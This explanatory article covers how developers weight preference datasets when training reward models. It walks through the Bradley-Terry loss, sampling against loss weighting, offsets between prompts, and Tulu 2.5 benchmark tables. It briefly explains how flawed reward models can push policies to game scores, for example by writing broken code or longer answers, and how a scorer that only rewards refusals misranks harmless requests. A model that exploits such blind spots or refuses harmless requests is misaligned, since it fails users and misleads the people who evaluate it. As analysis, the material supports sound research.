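# Weighting domains and sources in reward model training data

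## What is a reward model training mixture?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers train it on comparisons, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The training mixture is the set of comparison datasets used and the proportion of each. Open reward models are trained on combinations of public datasets covering conversation, code, mathematics, safety and reasoning. These datasets differ greatly in size and in where their labels come from, so developers must decide how much weight to give each one.

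Developers use the scores in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used N = 16 in experiments at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that has produced much of the evidence on this subject. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the language model, which is called the policy in this setting. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers also use reward models to filter data. They sample many answers to existing prompts, rank them by score and train on the best, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin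 and colleagues, 2025) calls rejection sampling. A blind spot in the reward model affects all of these uses. If its scores do not separate working code from broken code, best-of-N will let broken code through, and PPO may train the policy to write more of it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other while keeping the policy near its starting point. DPO takes less compute than PPO, and many experiments on preference data used it. Their results are therefore about policies, and any conclusions about reward models have to be inferred from them.

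### One comparison in numbers

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two answers and a label saying which answer is preferred. To learn from it, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first answer wins: σ(gap), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A gap of zero gives one half. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer the label prefers:

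loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports real scores that illustrate this. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer at 4.48 and the wrong one at 4.47. That gap of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.5025 that the correct answer is preferred, and a loss of 0.688. A third answer repeated the mistake at greater length and scored 4.66. The correct answer scored 0.18 lower than this one, which gives a probability of 0.455 and a loss of 0.787. If training widened the gap to 2 points in favor of the correct answer, the probability would rise to 0.88 and the loss would fall to 0.127.

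Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair has equal weight in the average, whichever dataset it came from, so a dataset with ten times as many pairs as another contributes ten times as many terms.

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out a judgment before giving a verdict. Developers train them with different objectives but on the same kinds of pairs, and still have to choose the proportions of the mixture.

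### Sources and domains

A source is one dataset of preference pairs with its own prompts, answers and labelling method. A domain is a kind of task, such as chat, code, math or safety. Sources and domains often don't correspond one to one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists HelpSteer3 as part of its reward model's training data. HelpSteer3 holds about 40,000 pairs on general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts, so doubling its weight to get more code also adds more of everything else in it. Math pairs may come from three or four sources in the same mixture.

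The label's meaning also varies by source. For chat, it usually records someone's taste. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) pairs Reddit comments and treats the one with more upvotes as better, although it's possible that no voter compared the two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five annotators rate most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It averaged the three most similar ratings and discarded pairs on which the annotators were too far apart or the average rounded to zero. Before this cleaning, the annotators agreed only moderately.

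For code, a program can check which answer is correct. One pair in RM-Bench asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and sends exact halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected answer looks tidy but fails the test because it calls Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. Training sets often get such pairs by deliberately adding bugs to code. The compilers of Code-Preference-Pairs did this and labelled the corrected version as preferred. They also removed comments pointing to the error so that a model could not learn the label from them, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

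Math labels can be based on whether a solution is correct. Ivison and colleagues made 6,949 pairs from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions. They took problems that the model had solved on one attempt and failed on another, then drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random.

A safety label depends on the prompt as much as on the answer. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) built pairs from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests with both refusals and compliant replies. A refusal is the preferred answer to "How to make a bomb?" and the rejected answer to "How to make a cake?" A reward model that had only learned to score refusals highly would rank the bomb pair correctly and the cake pair incorrectly.

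The reasoning pairs in the same mixture come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. An older reward model, ArmoRM, scored five answers to each prompt, without human votes or a program to check the results. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. A new reward model trained on these pairs learns, in part, to reproduce ArmoRM's scores, including its mistakes.

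Domain names are inconsistent. Magpie lists "reasoning" separately from math and coding, while *RM-R1* (2025) puts Code-Preference-Pairs under reasoning. The same prompts and answers can also count as two sources if they are labeled by different judges. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses 155,577 comparisons voted on by visitors to Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and a second copy of the same comparisons labeled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

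### Four ways to set a weight

The mixture weight of a source or domain is the share of training assigned to it. Developers set it in four ways and often combine several of them.

The most direct way to weight sources and domains is to set their sampling rates. When filling a batch with preference pairs for each training step, the developer can fix how many come from each source or domain, regardless of dataset size. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives math, code and safety equal quotas of prompts when training a generative reward model.

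Adding a small source to the pool two or three times has a similar effect and is simpler. Repetition can also happen unnoticed. For example, four answers to one prompt make one pair if the dataset's compiler matches only the best answer with a worse one, but up to six if every combination is included.

A loss weight multiplies each pair's contribution to the loss and leaves the pool of pairs unchanged. Driss and colleagues write the total loss as the sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ, where each pair has its own weight wᵢ. A source weight is the special case in which all pairs from one source have the same weight. Wang and colleagues weight pairs by the strength of the annotators' preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They point out that this can be seen as repeatedly sampling the pairs with stronger preferences. In theory the two methods are equivalent,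 since a pair that appears twice adds as much to the total as a pair whose loss is doubled.

The last way is to discard pairs, by capping or filtering. Ivison and colleagues capped the three largest sources in the mixture for their larger-data reward models at 60,908 pairs each, the size of their UltraFeedback set, and kept all of UltraFeedback and two small sources. Based on the sizes their paper lists before the cap, this reduced the share of StackExchange forum answers from 55 to 23 percent of the pool and raised the share of PRM800K from 0.8 to 2.7 percent without adding any pairs.

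Filtering is a less clean way to change a mixture's proportions, because it also changes what each source contains. The Skywork team began with about 378,000 pairs, some 93 percent of them from Magpie, and feared that Magpie would dilute the rest. They kept the top-scoring 30 percent of Magpie's math pairs and of its coding pairs, and 10 percent of its other pairs. Magpie still makes up 73 percent of the remaining 81,973 pairs, and its math pairs alone make up 36 percent. If a reward model improves after a cut like this, the improvement may come from the new proportions or from the better pairs. Comparing the result with a random cut of the same size would help separate these two effects.

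### Why pooling is already a choice

A developer who joins the source files together without choosing weights still sets them implicitly. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assembled a widely used pool of open preference data and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model in a single pass over it. Each pair counted once, so each source's share of the training equaled its share of the pairs. These shares can be calculated from the sizes of the pool's eight sources, which *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists.

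| Source | Contents and labels | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following and truthfulness; GPT-4 | 340,025 | 42.7% |
| UltraInteract | Complex reasoning tasks in preference trees | 161,927 | 20.3% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | Conversation; human annotators | 115,396 | 14.5% |
| SHP | Reddit comments; upvotes | 93,301 | 11.7% |
| HelpSteer | General prompts; human ratings | 37,131 | 4.7% |
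| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety and helpfulness; expert annotators | 26,874 | 3.4% |
| Distilabel-Capybara | Multi-turn dialogue; GPT-4 | 14,811 | 1.9% |
| Distilabel-Orca | Dialogue; GPT-4 | 6,926 | 0.9% |

The largest source is 49 times the size of the smallest. The table's only safety source makes up about a thirtieth of the training, and this may be so without anyone having decided it was the right amount.

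The size of a source also varies between mixtures. UltraFeedback contributes 340,025 pairs to this pool but 60,908 to the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, largely because the compilers drew different numbers of pairs from the answers to each prompt. HelpSteer contributes 37,131 pairs to this pool and 9,270 to those experiments. SHP contributes 93,301 pairs here and 198,556 to the mixture described in *UltraFeedback* (2023), where it makes up a quarter of the total. A seemingly minor preprocessing decision can therefore change a source's weight by a factor of two to six.

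Later mixtures have been both larger and smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a mixture of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, while the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on 82,000. Developers still pool public sources. For example, the mixture in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) combines four, including the 2024 Skywork collection.

### The benchmarks

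Researchers mostly use three public benchmarks to measure the effect of a change in the mixture. All three test whether the reward model scores a better answer above a worse one. They don't measure how well a policy performs after training against that reward model.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one in each item, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Its Chat category contains pairs with fairly obvious differences in quality. Chat Hard has trick questions and polished answers that respond to a slightly different prompt. Safety covers dangerous requests, where a refusal is the preferred answer, and harmless requests containing alarming words, where a refusal is the rejected one. Reasoning combines math solutions with code in six programming languages,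 and a fifth category, Prior Sets, reuses the test portions of older preference datasets. The benchmark averages the categories into one score.

Most categories in RewardBench 2 offer one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues divide the benchmark into Factuality, Precise Instruction Following (for example, answering without the letter u), Math, Safety, Focus and Ties. Focus tests whether an answer stays on the question. Ties uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model gives those answers similar scores and ranks them above wrong ones. There is no category for code, so a reward model trained on too little code could still score well.

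RM-Bench has four domains (Chat, Code, Math and Safety) and varies the style of the answers separately from their content. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. In the "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate in the "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the "hard" ones.

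## What does changing a source's weight do to the trained model?

Raising a source's weight makes errors on its pairs add more to the training loss. How much this changes the trained model depends on how well the model already ranks those pairs and whether it can treat them differently from pairs from other sources.

### The weighted loss and its gradient

Call the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score the margin of a pair, written m. The loss on one pair is then −log σ(m). If source s has mixture weight wₛ, and the weights add up to 1, the loss on the whole mixture is

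total loss = Σₛ wₛ × (average of −log σ(m) over the pairs in s)

Each training step moves the model's parameters a little way against the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), so the chain rule gives

gradient = −Σₛ wₛ × (average of (1 − σ(m)) × ∇m over the pairs in s)

Here ∇m is the gradient of the margin, the direction in which a change of parameters widens it fastest. A pair counts in proportion to its source's weight times 1 − σ(m), where 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the pair counts about 28 times less. The factor never exceeds 1, so a pair that the model gets wrong by 4 points counts only about twice as much as one with a margin of 0.

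### Effective weight

A source's effective weight is the share of the gradient it supplies. Suppose chat has 80 percent of the mixture and math 20 percent, and the model gives rejected answers an average probability of 0.1 in chat and 0.5 in math. Chat then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and math 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If ∇m is about the same size in both, math supplies 56 percent of the gradient, even though it is only 20 percent of the mixture. At the start of training, when all margins were near zero, it supplied 20 percent. As training continues, the balance shifts towards the sources whose answers the model still ranks badly.

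Inconsistent labels also raise a source's effective weight. If a source's labels follow any learnable pattern only 60 percent of the time, even a model that has learned the pattern perfectly gives the rejected answers an average probability of 0.48. With labels that are 99 percent consistent, the average is 0.02. The noisy source's gradient contributions point in opposite directions and cancel on average, so they mostly add noise to each training step. A high effective weight can therefore mean either that the model has much left to learn from a source or that the source's labels contradict each other.

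The size of ∇m also varies between domains. A standard reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's final internal representation of a prompt and answer into a score (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for this last layer, ∇m equals the difference between the two answers' representations. If the answers are nearly identical, this difference is small and the pair hardly changes the layer, even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. For the rest of the network, the paper derives an upper limit on the size of ∇m that grows with the size of this difference, assuming the network is smooth.

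Among RewardBench pairs with almost the same margin, those with more distant representations had larger gradients. Reasoning pairs were the closest together and had the weakest gradients, while Safety and Chat pairs were much farther apart. This makes sense because a working function and a version with one bug share nearly all their text, while a refusal and a compliant reply share very little. If code makes up 20 percent of the training mixture, it may therefore contribute much less than 20 percent of the gradient.

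Xie and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations, relative to a running average. They trained reward models from two small language models, each on 80,000 pairs from a broad public collection and on the Skywork data. The correction improved the models consistently, with gains of over 5 percent on RewardBench's Reasoning category. It assumes good data, however, because it raises the weight of any pair whose answers are nearly identical. Such answers may differ by one decisive error, but they may also be equally good, which makes the label meaningless.

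In generative reward models, a source with longer written judgments contributes more tokens to the loss, which can shift the balance between sources again.

### Sampling compared with loss factors

Suppose a developer wants to raise the weight of PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety source in the *RLHF Workflow* pool, from 3.4 percent to 20 percent. They can sample its pairs more often, or multiply the loss on safety pairs by 5.9 and the loss on all other pairs by 0.83. Both methods give the same average gradient, but individual steps differ a lot. In batches of 128 pairs, the size that Driss and colleagues used, sampling more often puts about 26 safety pairs in each batch. If the developer changes the loss instead, a batch contains about four safety pairs, each counting seven times as much as a non-safety pair, and roughly one batch in 80 contains none.

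An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, put this into a formula for two groups of data. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares the developer wants, f₁ and f₂ the shares in the data, and g₁ and g₂ the groups' gradients. The average squared gradient per example is

- with sampling: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂²
- with loss factors: (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂²

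The variance is this quantity minus the square of the average gradient, which is the same for both methods. In the safety example, if the gradients are equally large, the quantity is 1 for sampling and 1.85 for loss factors. The extra noise can limit how high a learning rate is safe. In a toy problem with one parameter, wanted shares of 0.4 and 0.6, and actual shares of 0.9 and 0.1, An and colleagues' conditions allow a learning rate of up to 2 with sampling but only 1/3 with loss factors. In their simulation at a learning rate of 0.5, training with loss factors started next to the better of two solutions and ended at the worse one.

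Raising a source's weight through sampling repeats its examples. In a run as long as one pass over the pool, a 20 percent share requires about 159,000 draws from 26,874 safety pairs, so the model trains on each pair about six times and may memorize it. If loss factors set the weight instead, the model trains on each pair once.

Li, Xu and colleagues (*Upsample or Upweight?*, 2024) compared the two methods in translation models, where English–Romanian had 600,000 sentence pairs and the other languages had 40 million or more. Oversampling cut the variance between batches from 2.25 to 0.62 and lowered the loss on Romanian faster, though both methods reached the same validation loss given enough steps. With heavy oversampling, however, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore recommend oversampling the small source early in training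 and returning to proportional sampling later.

They sampled each source in proportion to its size raised to the power 1/τ, which is a common rule. Setting τ = 1 leaves the shares as they are, and higher values make them more equal. With τ = 2 in the *RLHF Workflow* pool, UltraFeedback's share would fall from 42.7 to 26.6 percent and PKU-SafeRLHF's would rise from 3.4 to 7.5 percent.

Reward models usually train for far fewer steps than translation models, so the finding that both methods end up in the same place may not apply to them. Sampling is probably better for modest increases. For a very small source, a large increase means either noisy steps or many repetitions of the same pairs, and collecting more pairs may be better than either.

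### When sources disagree

Suppose the longer answer wins 80 percent of the chat pairs in a mixture and 40 percent of the math pairs. A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer learns one number, a bonus for the longer answer. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the bonus equals the share of all pairs that the longer answer wins, so the best bonus is the logit of that share, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

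A second model also has the prompt and can tell chat from math, so it learns one bonus for each.

| Math share of mixture | Longer answer wins | Bonus, length only | Bonus in chat, domain known | Bonus in math, domain known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 1.15 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| 90% | 44% | −0.24 | 1.39 | −0.41 |

The first model depends entirely on the weights. When math makes up less than 75 percent of the mixture, the model scores the longer answer higher and ranks 80 percent of chat pairs and 40 percent of math pairs correctly. Above 75 percent, it scores the shorter answer higher and ranks 20 percent of chat pairs and 60 percent of math pairs correctly. A benchmark that only counts correct rankings would show no change between 10 and 74 percent math, even though the score bonus for length shrinks steadily over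 that range. The change would affect a policy trained against the scores, because the reward for writing a longer answer is nearly three times as large at 10 percent math as at 50 percent.

The second model learns the same two numbers at any positive weights. Its loss is the sum of two terms that share no parameters, and multiplying either term by a positive number doesn't change which parameter values minimize it.

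The weights matter when sources conflict and the model can't fit them all. This can happen because the model is too small, its inputs don't reveal which source a pair came from, or it has too few pairs or training steps to learn the difference. Real reward models read the prompt and can easily tell a math problem from small talk. They may have much more trouble distinguishing two chat sources that have similar prompts but annotators with different preferences. For such sources, a large reward model is limited in much the same way as the length-only model, and the sources' relative weights determine which annotators' preferences it learns.

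### Do weights matter in large networks?

Large neural networks can fit almost any training set, so they may resolve nearly all such conflicts by themselves. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this with loss factors in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with 5,000 of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs, or full passes over the data. They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

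The factor 1 − σ(m) helps explain this. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss only by widening the margins. For large margins, 1 − σ(m) is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. If the margins keep growing, a fixed shift of 5.5 eventually makes no difference.

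Reward model training normally stops long before that point. BERT needed over 100 epochs before the effect of the heaviest weights settled, but developers usually train it for three or four. The reward model in *RLHF Workflow* made a single pass over its data. When margins are a few points, even the 0.69 shift from doubling a weight is substantial. Contradictory labels are a weaker reason to expect weights to matter. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the labels, the effect of the weights still faded, because the network had enough capacity and time to memorize the flipped examples.

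They also found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so limits the margins, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common regularizer, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions even after long training, when loss factors did not undo the imbalance. Capping a source may therefore have a more lasting effect than lowering its loss factor by the same proportion.

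Later theory mostly explains these findings. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally why the effect of weighting fades, based on margins and the kinds of solution that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights affect generalization through the margins and through how closely the weighted training data matches the target data.

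The most direct evidence on reward models comes from Driss and colleagues, who trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for one epoch on votes from Arena and tested it on science, math and coding pairs. With equal weights, its test loss was 0.6631, not much better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair even odds. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.5572. The weights learned on this model also improved a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch. Weights clearly matter at this length of training. But each pair had its own weight, so the method could remove bad pairs within a source. Changing the weight of a whole source can't do that, so it may achieve less.

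Weights can also help when every label is correct. Driss and colleagues prove this for a linear model with two useful features and an effective penalty on large coefficients. The penalty prevents a perfect fit, so some error remains. Choosing the training examples well moves that error onto a feature that hardly varies in the target domain. When both features vary equally there, this selection has no advantage over using all the data.

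### Scores have no common scale across prompts

Some properties of a reward model are beyond the reach of any mixture weights. If a model's scores for all answers to one prompt rise by 100 points, every margin for that prompt stays the same, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. In general, let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt,

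[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. A reward model could therefore score every math answer 5 points higher and every chat answer 5 points lower without changing the loss. Changing the sources' weights can't rule this out, because no term in the loss compares a math answer with a chat answer. The model's actual offsets depend on where its training started and on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

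The offsets are large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six open reward models, including the one from Tulu 3 and two others trained on pairs. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, compared with about zero percent of the variation in human ratings of the same answers.

The offsets do carry some information about quality, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the scores to pick the best 30 percent of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts in the older HelpSteer data, where average quality does differ between prompts. When they removed each model's offsets by subtracting its average score on other answers to the same prompt, the selected answers got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The loss does not constrain the offsets, but the models had apparently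 learned something about quality that carried over between prompts.

Developers who need comparable scores can add absolute ratings or comparisons between answers to different prompts. Absolute ratings determine the offsets, because a model trained to predict a rating of 3 is penalized for answering 103. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons across prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, answers to different prompts also differ more on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. It's less clear how an annotator should compare answers to very different tasks, such as a proof and a poem.

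### What this means for PPO

Offsets don't affect best-of-N, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. They affect rejection sampling if the developer ranks answers to different prompts together. Their effect on PPO is more complicated.

PPO subtracts a baseline from each answer's score and raises the probability of answers that score above it. The baseline is a second network's estimate of the average score the policy gets on the prompt. Suppose two chat answers score 10.2 and 9.8 and two math answers score 1.2 and 0.8. With correct baselines of 10 and 1, the better answer in each domain is 0.2 above its baseline and the worse one is 0.2 below. If the baseline network still estimates 5 for every prompt, both chat answers are far above the baseline and both math answers are far below it, so PPO reinforces the worse chat answer and discourages the better math answer.

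Wu and colleagues prove that two reward models that differ only by an offset can produce different PPO updates from the same starting point, because the baseline network must first learn the offset. DPO doesn't have this problem. The damage is limited, since in the simplest policy gradient methods a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average update, so a bad one only adds noise. In PPO the baseline's errors may not cancel exactly, because PPO limits the size of its updates and uses the baseline to spread credit over the tokens of an answer.

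A simple way to cancel the offset is to compare scores only between answers to the same prompt. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) trained its policy on the difference between an answer's score and the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that many recent systems replace the baseline network with group-based methods such as RLOO and GRPO, which sample several answers to each prompt and compare their scores with each other.

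Subtracting an offset doesn't change the spread of scores, which also differs between domains. Within a prompt, the loss pushes the gap between two answers' scores towards the logit of the probability that the first is labeled better. The ideal gap is 1.39 for a kind of chat comparison whose labels are 80 percent consistent, and 4.6 for a kind of math comparison whose labels are 99 percent consistent. PPO then gets a signal more than three times as strong from math, only because the math labels are more consistent. GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group, which removes most of this difference. A developer using PPO would have to rescale the scores by domain or change how many prompts of each kind the policy trains on.

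## What did the Tulu 2.5 experiments find about mixing sources?

In 2024 Ivison and colleagues ran the first broad open comparison of preference sources and released the resulting models as Tulu 2.5. Most of these models descend from Tulu 2, a family of chat models the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 2. The team first trained policies on one source at a time. They then trained reward models on UltraFeedback alone and on a mix of six sources, and used them to select answers and to train policies with PPO. The smaller reward model scored far higher on RewardBench when trained on the mix, but the policies trained against it did slightly worse.

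### Policies trained on a single source

In the first experiment, Ivison and colleagues used DPO, which requires no separate reward model, to train the 13-billion-parameter (13B) Tulu 2 on each of 13 datasets separately. They used UltraFeedback twice with different labels, producing 14 policies in total. They tested each policy on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The table omits factuality, where every policy scored within a point of the starting model.

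| Source | Labels | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mean of aspects | AI | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
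| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Votes | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca | AI | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Votes | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800K | Human | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
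| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| *Starting model* | – | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback performed best, with about an eighth as many pairs as the two forum sources. GPT-4 had given each UltraFeedback answer an overall score and separate ratings for aspects such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Choosing the preferred answer by its mean aspect rating worked slightly better than choosing it by the overall score. HelpSteer also has ratings by aspect, and it nearly matched HH-RLHF with a seventeenth as many pairs.

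The quality of the answers made little difference to average scores. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models, and the resulting policies averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. The origin of the prompts had clearer effects on particular skills. UltraFeedback is already a mixture of prompts from several older collections. Pairs with prompts from one of these, a collection of shared chatbot conversations called ShareGPT, gave the best instruction following of any single collection but lowered safety to 87.5.

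Some sources lowered the model's scores. Chatbot Arena 2024 reduced safety from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's voters tend to prefer toxic answers. Voters who merely dislike refusals could have had a similar effect, because half of the safety score comes from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that resemble them. StackExchange and SHP-2 each lowered coding by about five points, even though StackExchange includes a lot of programming advice.

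Newer comparisons only partly support this ranking. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight more recent policies with DPO on five open datasets. On all eight, UltraFeedback beat HelpSteer but lost to the preference mixture from Tulu 3, Ai2's next generation of models. That mixture overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback, so the result suggests that the right additions to UltraFeedback can help a policy.

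The advantage of AI labels over human ones hasn't held up as a general rule for reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a 70B reward model on human annotations, and it scored 94.1 on RewardBench. The human datasets in the Tulu 2.5 comparison may just have been weak.

### The same sources in reward models

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison for five sources, this time using PPO with a reward model. They cut the larger sources to 60,908 pairs, trained a 13B reward model on each source, and ran PPO on prompts from that source. They also trained policies with DPO on the same pairs.

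| Source | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |

The sources rank in the same order by average score under DPO and PPO, so at this scale the DPO results predicted which source would make the best reward model. However, they predicted side effects poorly. StackExchange and Nectar lowered coding scores under DPO, but under PPO the policy's coding score stayed at or above its starting value of 45.1 with every reward model in the table. Chatbot Arena also hurt safety less under PPO, with a safety score of 79.4 compared with 67.3 under DPO.

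A likely reason is that DPO trains the policy on the source's own answers, which can teach it the habits of forum posts, while in PPO the source only affects the reward model's scores. If a source harms coding or safety in a DPO experiment, that result therefore needs a separate check on reward models.

### The six-source mix

For the mix, Ivison and colleagues took the best performers of each kind from the DPO comparison and added PRM800K for math. The result has 259,851 pairs:

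- UltraFeedback, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar: 60,908 pairs each, or 23.4 percent each
- HelpSteer: 9,270 pairs, or 3.6 percent
- PRM800K: 6,949 pairs, or 2.7 percent

These shares result from the cap on the large sources. Ivison and colleagues reported no other shares and didn't remove sources one at a time. StackExchange had produced the second-lowest coding score in the DPO comparison, but it made up almost a quarter of the mix, which had no source devoted to code.

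The Tulu 2.5 experiments used reward models with 13B and 70B parameters, trained on UltraFeedback alone and on the mix. The policy in every PPO run below is the 13B Tulu 2. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers a policy's answers to those of a reference model.

| Measure | 13B, UltraFeedback | 13B, mix | 70B, UltraFeedback | 70B, mix |
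|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | | | | |
| Chat | 74.3 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| Chat Hard | 49.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| Safety | 52.2 | 85.9 | 63.7 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 65.9 |
| Prior Sets | 67.9 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| Total | 61.0 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| **Best-of-16** | | | | |
| Average | 56.9 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
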